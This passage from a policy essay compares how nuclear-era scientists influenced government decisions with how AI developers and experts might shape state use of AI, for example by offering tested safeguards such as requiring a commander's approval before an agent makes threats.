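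The hydrogen bomb decision is the closest precedent for the Pentagon's recent break with Anthropic. Truman could overrule Oppenheimer because Teller and others were willing to build the weapon, and the Pentagon could drop Anthropic because OpenAI agreed to terms within hours. In both cases, refusal had little effect on policy while others who were equally qualified were ready to take over. Private ownership gives developers more independence than government scientists had, but it doesn't by itself prevent the government from replacing a developer that refuses.

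### When persuading states could work

If state control made governments the main audience again, experts' influence would depend heavily on what they asked for. They would probably have little success asking a government to give up a capability it expects a rival to develop. The committee that opposed developing the hydrogen bomb had legal standing, famous members and direct access to top officials, but the government went ahead anyway.

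Experts could expect much better results with self-protecting designs, which let a state pursue the same aims at less risk. The nearest equivalent of a locked bomb is an agent that needs a commander's approval before it makes a threat. Officials might still resist the delay, as the Joint Chiefs did. They might also install the safeguard but set it so loosely that it did nothing. Researchers would need a working version and evidence of how much delay it adds, and they would need to keep checking the safeguard after the ministry agreed to it.

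Self-restraining designs, such as a mutual limit on threats, would need conditions more like those before the ABM Treaty. Leaders would have to want an agreement for other reasons, experts on both sides would need years of contact, and each side would need a way to detect cheating. American scientists presented their case against missile defenses at a Pugwash conference in early 1964, and the treaty followed eight years later. AI systems could change many times in eight years, so researchers would have to start before governments were ready to negotiate and work on general methods instead of rules for a particular model.

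Timing matters for the simpler designs as well. The Franck committee finished its report ten days after officials had settled on an unannounced attack. Sandia's engineers had a lock to offer soon after political leaders began to worry about the weapons in Europe. If experts can show a tested design when an accident or a near miss alarms a government, they have a reasonable chance of getting it adopted, even if the same officials ignored them a year earlier.
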